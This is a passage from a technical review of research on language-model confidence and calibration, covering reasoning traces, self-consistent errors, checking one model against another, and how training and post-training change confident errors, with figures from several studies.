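When a model reasons before answering, it adds its own material to the prompt, which usually makes its answer look more certain. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on MMLU, a benchmark with more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects. The models answered once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and by more for wrong answers than for right ones.

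Probabilities may have risen more for wrong answers partly because they started lower and had more room to rise. A stronger comparison uses only the questions on which a model chose the same letter both times, so its accuracy could not change. Calibration error on these questions still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

A model's confidence can rise even when its reasoning contradicts its answer. In one example, a model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, but then chose bradycardia anyway. The choice was correct, and its probability was about 10 points higher than when the model answered directly.

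There is a simple reason why reasoning would push the final probability up. A model predicts its answer from everything already in the prompt, including its own reasoning. Suppose its reasoning leads to B in 60% of attempts and to C in 40%, and after either line of reasoning it gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. Over many attempts, the probability of B is:

P(B) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

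But after any single attempt, the model gives the letter it chose a probability of 0.99, whether that letter is B or C. Most of the uncertainty is now about which line of reasoning the model will write, and repeated sampling can still reveal it.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case in models that answer questions about images. The researchers repeatedly asked a model to reason further and answer again, keeping all its earlier replies in the conversation. After one round, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1 and stayed there, although the model did not become more accurate. On one set of questions, answers also tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often, even if they were wrong. This is close to what we would expect if confidence tracked the volume of supporting text, although here the model wrote that text itself.

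Reasoning can make the final probability misleading, not just uninformative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter version, answers with higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

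Reasoning can also turn uncertainty about a fact into a confident mistake. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model declined to answer a question about a date when it reasoned briefly, but when it reasoned for longer, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year. The paper describes this as confirmation bias, in which the model recalls or invents details that support its first guess. One example can't show how common this is, but the paper also found that longer reasoning led models to attempt more answers and make more errors.

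Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers either as their own replies or as messages from a user. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. For percentage ratings, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The question and answer were the same in both versions, so volume, familiarity and correctness can't account for the difference.

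*Reasoning Shift* (2026) kept a model's partial reasoning the same and changed the other text in the prompt. On average, the model gave the same reasoning a higher confidence rating when the prompt contained additional context. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that extra passages raise stated confidence, though here too the effect may depend on the kind of text.

### When reasoning improves confidence

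Other studies have found that reasoning makes confidence more accurate. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as they reasoned. The researchers attribute this to the models exploring alternatives and backtracking. The non-reasoning models also benefited when the prompt showed them how to do this.

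The studies disagree partly because they scored confidence differently. Yoon and colleagues studied the confidence models express in words, while Fu, Conde and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer letter. The models also reasoned differently. A few steps towards one answer add support for it, but a model that tries an alternative can find reasons against its first answer. Still, reasoning doesn't always improve confidence ratings, since reasoning models had a worse calibration error than non-reasoning models on PopQA's obscure subjects.

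Reasoning can also help a model judge whether it can solve a problem. Fu and colleagues' first test, which used unfinished mathematics solutions, did not show whether the model's growing certainty was justified. In a second test, they compared the trained model's judgments with whether it solved each of 440 problems.

| Solution shown | AUROC | Average score on solved problems minus unsolved ones |
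|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| First quarter | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| First half | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| First three-quarters | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The scores for right and wrong solutions moved further apart as more text was shown, so the score depended on what the solutions contained and not only on the amount of text. Much of the improvement came in the last quarter, when the text showed whether the solution had reached a definite answer. The score may have depended largely on that.

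The same trained model had become more confident after reading false sentences about trivia. A model can check the steps of a mathematical solution against one another, but a false sentence about a person or a place may contain no sign that it is false.

Even in mathematics, a model can become more certain of a wrong answer as it writes. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty fell by similar amounts during correct and incorrect reasoning. How it fell still helped predict whether the final answer was right, because the two kinds of reasoning differed at certain stages.

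### Why long reasoning is a sign of doubt

A model's longest reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers, which suggests that more material doesn't always mean more confidence. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, used the length of a model's written reasoning, or trace, as a confidence score, with shorter traces counting as more confident. They tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on ten sets of questions. On average, length's AUROC was within 0.02 or 0.03 of that of the models' stated confidence ratings. For one model, OpenThinker2, length's AUROC averaged 0.728 and reached 0.81 on trivia.

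Harder questions get longer responses, so length might only show that a question is hard. To check this, Devic and colleagues compared mathematics problems of similar difficulty and found that length still predicted correctness better than chance. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more tightly by comparing ten attempts at each problem. When a model got a problem right only some of the time, its wrong attempts were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than its right ones, and this held for both small models tested.

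Trace length seems to work as a confidence signal partly because it reflects hesitation. Devic and colleagues identified forking tokens, points where a model's probabilities are spread over several possible continuations. In reasoning models these are often words such as "maybe" and "wait". For OpenThinker2, counting just one such word, usually "maybe", gave an average AUROC of 0.724, almost as good as measuring the length of the whole trace. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also found more hedging words per 1,000 characters in wrong traces, after allowing for length, though the difference was reliable on only one of two tasks.

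Accessibility covers ease as well as amount, and in Koriat's letter experiments the two usually went together. In a long trace they don't, because the model has produced a lot of text but has taken many steps, and perhaps several false starts, to reach an answer. The closest human equivalent may be a slow response, and Koriat's students had a lower feeling of knowing when they were slow to begin recalling letters. The evidence on trace length therefore counts against a theory based on amount alone, but it is compatible with the accessibility model if ease matters more than amount.

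However, the length of a trace shows how easily the model reached its answer, not whether the model uses that information when rating its confidence. In Devic and colleagues' results, stated ratings and trace length were only loosely correlated, and adding the two scores after putting them on the same scale worked best in 110 of 120 comparisons. If the ratings had already taken full account of ease, adding length should have helped little.

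The source of the link between length and errors is less clear. Devic and colleagues found it only after models had been trained to reason. One common training method, GRPO, could produce it by accident, because it divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which makes the penalty smaller for long answers. But when the researchers trained a model without this division, its wrong answers to trivia questions were still longer, averaging 1,314 characters compared with 1,003 for right ones.

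Althoubi disputes that reasoning training is responsible. On open-ended mathematics problems, length predicted errors equally well whether Qwen3's reasoning mode was on or off, and the strongest result, an AUROC of 0.965, came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi did reproduce Devic and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions, and concludes that the difference comes from the answer format. Devic and colleagues tested only models derived from Qwen and acknowledge that their findings may not hold for others. They also found that length predicts errors less well on very hard questions.

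The length of a reasoning trace is too crude a measure for judging a single answer. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but that the lengths of the two groups overlapped a great deal. *SELFDOUBT* reports that both length and stated confidence ratings are inconsistent from model to model, and proposes comparing how often a model expresses doubt with how often it checks its work. A model that writes "maybe" has dealt with the doubt only if it then tests the idea.

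*U-Space* also tested the effect of length by making the reasoning longer while keeping the question and answer the same. The added text contained nothing that should have changed the model's certainty, but some of the uncertainty scores tested rose and others fell, because they combine information from the tokens in different ways. A change in confidence after a model writes more text can therefore come from how researchers calculate the score.

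## Does repeated sampling catch errors that a model repeats?

Semantic entropy and voting both rely on a model's wrong answers varying between samples, so they can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *SAC3* (2023) gives the example of a model that consistently said 3691 was not prime because it was divisible by 7 and 13. In fact 3691 is prime, but more samples would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

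Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent when the model's main answer is wrong and all 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, match it in meaning. If any sample differs, they call the error inconsistent.

The sampling temperature affects which errors count as self-consistent. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a one-word wrong answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time. All 15 samples would match in 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would give the wrong answer about 98.8% of the time, and all 15 would match in 83% of attempts. Sampling at a higher temperature, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would therefore expose some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent.

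### How common these errors are and how well scores detect them

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The researchers suggest that misconceptions in the training data could be one cause, but they did not test this.

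How often a model repeats the same wrong answer probably depends a lot on the type of question. In Fu and colleagues' trivia experiment, the model gave the same wrong answer in at least 80% of samples for only about 3% of the questions it always got wrong. Repeated errors seem to be much more common on hard multiple-choice questions.

To test error detection, Tan and colleagues built one set of answers in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was inconsistent. Both sets had the same numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

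| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states, different questions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states, same kind of questions | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The values below 0.5 arise mostly because the errors were selected for their consistency, not because models are more consistent when they are wrong. If all the errors have an entropy of zero, as do 80% of the correct answers, then a correct answer ties with an error in 80% of pairs and looks less certain in the other 20%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Any set of errors selected this way would give a similar result.

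The other scores are more informative because the researchers did not use them to select the errors. These scores all fell on self-consistent errors but stayed above 0.5 on average. The models' hidden states therefore carried some information about these errors that repeated sampling missed, although a classifier may partly be detecting which questions are hard.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

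Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes a model repeat its mistakes. Eight open models each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, count twice among the eight because each was tested with its reasoning mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so training and size can't explain differences between them.

For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, would be the same:

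collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of wrong samples for the problem, nₐ is the number of those that give the answer a, and the sum covers each distinct wrong answer. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of them answer 12, one answers 15 and one answers 20. The index is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

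| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME, open-ended | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC, open-ended | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. Four of the increases could individually be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that the index rose every time, though the comparisons cover only two sets of weights.

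A reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong, and the hard ones that remain may be those that everyone gets wrong in the same way. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.12.

Repeated sampling can reveal a reasoning model's uncertainty only if different attempts reach different answers. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning makes such disagreement less common when the model is wrong.

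### Why majority voting lost little

If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins the vote three to one when the five wrong answers all differ, but loses five to three when they are all the same. Voting should therefore be less useful the more often wrong answers match.

But reasoning also reduced the number of problems where collisions could matter. The share of problems with three or fewer right answers out of eight averaged 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. When most samples are right, the right answer nearly always wins the vote, however the errors are distributed. In at most 0.2% of cases, voting gave the wrong answer to a problem that a model mostly got right.

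On MATH-500, voting achieved 25% of the possible improvement in accuracy for both the four reasoning models and the other four models. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for the others, because they already got about 96% of the problems right from a single sample and had less room to improve.

To test more directly whether collisions make voting less accurate, Althoubi examined problems where at least one sample, but fewer than half, was right. Voting found the right answer to 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. We would expect a lower rate for reasoning models if they produce more collisions, but the difference could be due to chance.

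Agreement also remained a good sign of correctness in these models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, agreement had an AUROC of 0.95 on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on. On the other four problem sets combined, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. So agreement can still work well on a test where most errors are not self-consistent, even though it fails on those that are.

### High agreement on hard science questions

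Agreement was a less reliable sign of correctness in Ding's study of OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its shared answer was wrong in 36% of them.

Many of these errors persisted when different students ran the test with their own prompts. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. Ding found a similar pattern in newer models, using 48 questions and ten samples per question. The most consistent model was again not the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions.

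When Ding reordered the options, the results showed that some of the agreement between samples came from the options' positions. Reordering also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although these estimates are uncertain with only 48 questions. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. A bias like this affects every sample in the same way, so it can raise agreement without the model having any more information about the answer. Reordering the options between samples would reveal some of this false agreement.

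*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports a weaker link between agreement and correctness in two small models, which answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times. On the questions where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's result was close to the 25% expected from guessing and lower than its accuracy on questions where its agreement was low.

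Voting reduced accuracy, if only slightly in some cases, on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Accuracy fell on questions where the most common answer was wrong. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly because accuracy rose a lot on a few questions.

Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter a token probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next most likely letter. Among samples for the same question, this margin did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That may help explain why none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set that Althoubi tested reliably beat a plain vote.

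### Does confidence reverse, or only become less useful?

Koriat found that when the common answer to a question is wrong, people tend to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. An agreement score, which counts matching answers across samples, must show the same reversal. If a model gives one wrong answer in 70% of samples and the right answer in 30%, the wrong answer gets the higher score. A fair comparison between models and people therefore requires a confidence measure that isn't based on agreement.

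Most evidence of that kind shows confidence becoming less able to separate correct answers from errors, rather than becoming higher for errors. On Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, token probability and P(True) averaged AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.66. Bahuguna compared samples for the same question and found no reliable difference in either direction. Across different questions, even agreement was usually still somewhat informative. Ding's figures imply that GPT-4.1 was right on 52% of high-agreement cases and about 35% of the rest, while GPT-4.1 mini was right on 64% and about 32%.

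A few results suggest that higher confidence can accompany lower accuracy. Llama-3-8B's high-agreement answers were less accurate than its low-agreement ones, but only 21 of the 151 questions in Bahuguna's main test were in the high-agreement group. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned, its token probability tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence ratings had an AUROC below 0.5 when its prompt contained only false passages.

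None of these studies repeated Koriat's comparison, which separates questions by whether the usual answer is right and then compares confidence in right and wrong answers within each group. Self-consistent errors don't allow this comparison, because the model never gives a right answer to compare with the wrong one. The comparison requires questions that a model usually, but not always, gets wrong.

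### Obscure subjects or popular misconceptions?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on where repeated errors occur. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people of varying fame. When an answer was wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model writes its answer. If this changed the model's output more than it did for a typical correct answer, they called the error associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the person. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city closely linked with him. They called the other errors unassociated.

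| Popularity of the person (Llama 3) | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors were about 1% of all errors on the least popular people and 29% on the most popular. They were also much harder to detect by sampling. Agreement among five samples separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.62. Llama's token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively.

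These results suggest that sampling works better on obscure subjects, where a model's guesses tend to vary, than on famous ones, where a strong but misleading association can produce the same answer each time. They also support the idea that confidence reflects what a model recalls more than whether it is correct. Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct answers. Even the best classifier Cheang and colleagues trained on Llama's hidden states reached only 0.69 on them.

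But associated errors can vary between samples, and an AUROC of 0.62 means that checking for agreement still caught some of them. They also need not be popular misconceptions, since a model can link a famous person to the wrong city even if few people make the same mistake. None of the studies described here counts self-consistent errors separately for obscure subjects and popular misconceptions.

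A model could also repeat errors about obscure subjects if it always falls back on the same guess. Ni and colleagues found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. In a multiple-choice question from Abdallah and colleagues, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. A preference for famous names could cause the same mistake in every sample, whether or not the question's subject is famous.

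Models can also be confidently wrong about things they have learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined questions that a model answered wrongly despite having the right knowledge. Many of these answers had high token probability and low semantic entropy. Repeated errors therefore don't always come from missing knowledge, and rewording the question may be enough to expose them. In the example from *SAC3*, the model kept answering that 3691 is not prime, but answered correctly when the question was reworded.

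### Checking answers with a second model

The main remedy is to compare a model's answers with those of another model, which may not have learned the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how much more a model agrees with itself than with others:

extra disagreement = similarity among the model's own answers − similarity to other models' answers

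If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to other models' answers, the extra disagreement is the difference, 0.55. The method adds this to the model's disagreement with itself, 0.05, for a total uncertainty of 0.60.

One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. Extra disagreement best separated right answers from wrong ones when a model's own answers agreed most, which is when self-consistency is least useful. Total uncertainty also ranked answers better than self-disagreement alone, with both methods using ten samples per question.

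The second model can help detect errors without writing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a network to estimate how well any method could detect errors from a model's agreement with itself. Existing methods were already close to that limit. Adding a second model raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker. To save money, they proposed consulting the second model only when the first model's self-agreement was neither high nor low. But if the first model repeats an error in every sample, this rule accepts it without consulting the second.

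Tan and colleagues combined their classifier with one trained on the hidden states of a second model as it read the first model's answer. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained and tested on different kinds of questions, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when the kind was the same. Both classifiers need answers already marked right or wrong and access to the models' internal activity.

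Part of that gain probably comes from the second model knowing more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 without a second model. It rose to 0.836–0.845 with 3-billion-parameter models and to 0.869–0.879 with models of 70 billion parameters or more. With the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination did not use the first model's hidden states.

Several models can also vote on the answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) drew 12 solutions per problem from one large Qwen model. Having several different models vote on these solutions gave the right answer on 56.7% of problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 36.7% for taking Qwen's most common answer. That test had only 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

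### When models share the same errors

Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models' self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance.

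The two figures measure different things. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong. A second model gets 80 of them right and gives the same wrong answer on 12 of the other 20. The second model repeats 12% of the first model's errors, but the two agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. A second model can therefore catch many errors even if it often shares the mistakes it does make. Tan and colleagues also used free-text answers, which give models more ways to be wrong than multiple-choice questions with three incorrect options.

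Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report something similar for models that judge other models' work. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula shows how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

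effective number = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Shared errors were even more common among the most accurate judges. A second opinion may therefore become less independent as models improve.

Shared errors can also make a vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

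Liu calculates how often a panel will unanimously agree on a wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect:

share of undetectable errors = P(all M models are wrong) × sᴹ

Suppose four models (M = 4) are each wrong 40% of the time, and a model that is wrong has a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer that other models also tend to give (s = 0.5). If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 2.6% of questions and agree on the same wrong answer on 0.16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, these figures rise to 19% and 1.2% in Liu's model.

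In Liu's tests, all the models gave the same wrong answer on 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions, 3% of the GPQA Diamond questions and none of the AIME problems. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro rate to the multiple-choice format, but GPQA Diamond is also multiple-choice, with fewer options, and its rate is much lower, so the format can't be the whole explanation. In some of these cases the official answer may be wrong, which would look the same as an error shared by every model.

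## Can training make confidence follow correctness?

Training can directly change a model's confidence, while consulting a second model leaves it unchanged. Researchers can record which questions a model answers correctly, then adjust its weights until its confidence predicts those results better.

How much training can help depends on what information the model has. If it has only retrieved cues, such as a familiar name or an answer that comes easily, training can change how much each cue counts. Its average AUROC would rise, but it would still be confident on deceptive questions, where most of the cues favour a wrong answer. If the model also has separate information about correctness, training should make its confidence reflect that information, so confidence should fall on deceptive questions. None of the training experiments described here scored deceptive questions separately, so the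 evidence on this point is indirect.

### Learning facts can weaken self-judgment

Fu and colleagues taught seven open models the answers to factual questions, then measured how well each model's yes/no answerability judgment predicted whether it would answer correctly. They then trained the judgment too.

| Model | Change in accuracy from learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgment training too |
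|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +2 points | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +12 | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7 | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +6 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +4 | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Learning facts raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered the AUROC of their judgments in six. Most of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, but Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell almost to 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B more often output "no" for questions it could answer, while the 14B and 32B models more often output "yes" for questions they got wrong.

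A longer experiment with Qwen2.5-7B produced a larger drop in AUROC, from 0.688 to 0.519 on questions kept out of training, though three further runs with somewhat different settings averaged 0.627. Accuracy on these questions also fell, from 67% to 55%, so the training may simply have damaged the model. A gentler way of teaching the facts left accuracy at 68%, but AUROC still fell to 0.603.

This is a problem for the idea that models have something like Hart's monitor. Such a directory of stored facts should gain an entry whenever the model learns a fact, without separate training. The results make more sense if the judgment relies on cues whose meaning changes when the weights change. For example, a weak association with an answer might have indicated ignorance before the update, but afterwards the model might answer correctly from an equally weak one.

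### Training the judgment on a changing model

Fu and colleagues designed a method to keep the judgment up to date as a model learns. It starts with the gentler way of teaching facts, in which the model writes 32 answers to each question and the researchers replace only the wrong part. If it answers that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, they change the name to Jane Austen and train the model on the name alone. They save copies of the model at several points during this training.

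Next, they test which questions each copy can answer, and train a separate set of added weights to predict the results. Suppose the first two copies get a question wrong and the next two get it right. The correct prediction is "no" for the first two and "yes" for the others, although the question is the same. A prediction based only on the wording would have to give all four copies the same confidence, and could do no better than 50%. To do better, it has to use something that changes as the model learns.

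In the last stage, the model reasons briefly, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. This stage uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model gets 2 points for saying "yes" to a question it can answer and getting it right, and 0.5 for a justified "no" with a good explanation. It loses 1 point for saying "no" to an answerable question, and 2 for saying "yes" to a question beyond its knowledge and getting it wrong. The table shows results for 1,000 trivia questions kept out of training.

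| Training so far | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| Facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| Facts and judgment | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| All three stages | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

Training the judgment more than made up for the loss, but the final model still answered "yes" to 43% of the questions it got wrong. On the original model, which had learned no new facts, an earlier training method called EliCal reached an AUROC of 0.810 but lowered accuracy to 62%. The newer method's advantage is therefore that it works after a model has learned new facts. It doesn't seem to extract more information than earlier training could.

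The improvement partly carried over to other question sets without further training. AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.810 on SelfAware (which includes unanswerable questions), from 0.665 to 0.733 on Natural Questions, and from 0.597 to 0.644 on WebQuestions. These gains are modest, and EliCal did about as well on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. We might expect the gains to carry over more fully if the model had gained access to a general record of its own correctness.

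A trained judgment also goes out of date as the model learns new facts. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B three batches of facts in turn. Without retraining, the AUROC of a judgment trained on the first batch fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%. Most of what it had learned was still useful two batches later, but its "yes" answers were much less trustworthy. When the researchers retrained it after each batch, AUROC stayed near 0.80 and the illusion rate fell to about 20%.

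The training failed completely on Llama 2, an older model family. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions started with AUROCs of about 0.52. After training on facts and judgment, they answered 63.5% and 70.1% of questions correctly, but both had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn answers without learning to tell when its answers are right. But a model that gives every question the same score also has an AUROC of 0.5, so these models may have learned to give the same judgment every time. The result therefore doesn't show that they had no useful information about whether their answers were right.

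Even after training that rewarded correct judgments, Qwen2.5-7B became more confident when it read false sentences about a question's subject, which suggests that it still relied on cues. This result is the closest these experiments come to a test on deceptive questions, and it favours the view that training reweights cues.

### How chatbot training multiplies confident errors

Developers also change a model's confidence unintentionally when they post-train a base model into a chatbot. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

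| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The base models' confident answers were right 96% or 97% of the time, about as often as their probabilities implied. After post-training, the models were confident much more often, and between 74% and 89% of their confident answers were right. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models are better calibrated than models after reinforcement learning.

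The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's counts differ. Confident errors by Qwen3-8B rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in a test of prompt formats. That test also shows the chat format accounts for part of the increase. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when they received a bare question instead.

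The paper also followed one version of Llama 3.1 8B through its post-training. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on example answers raised the number to 258, training on preferences between pairs of answers to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results to 852. Confident correct answers also became almost four times as common, so much of the change was a general shift towards certainty. But confident errors grew faster, rising from 4% to 13% of confident answers.

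For the preference stage, the paper offers a mathematical explanation. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows the model a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training widens the gap between them, measured by how much it has raised the log-probability of one relative to the other. The pressure to widen the gap further is:

pressure = β × σ(−β × gap)

β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the gap is zero, the pressure is half of β. When β × gap reaches 3, it is about 5% of β, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep making the model more certain of the preferred answer, even about a subject on which it has learned almost nothing.

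Limiting the gap reduced this effect, mostly in long training. After one pass through the data, Mistral-7B made 1,591 confident errors with the limit and 1,630 without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the limit and 2,409 without it, and its accuracy was 47.6% with the limit and 43.8% without it. Eight passes is a stress test, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the benefit was small.

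Limiting a model's certainty does not give it information it lacks, so when a model makes a confident error, it matters whether the right answer was available to it. *The Alignment Paradox* examined 500 such errors from each of two post-trained models and ranked the first token of the right answer among all the tokens the model could have written. PopQA contains many rare facts, while the facts in TriviaQA are more common.

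| Model and questions | Median rank of the right answer | In the top five | Below the top 100 |
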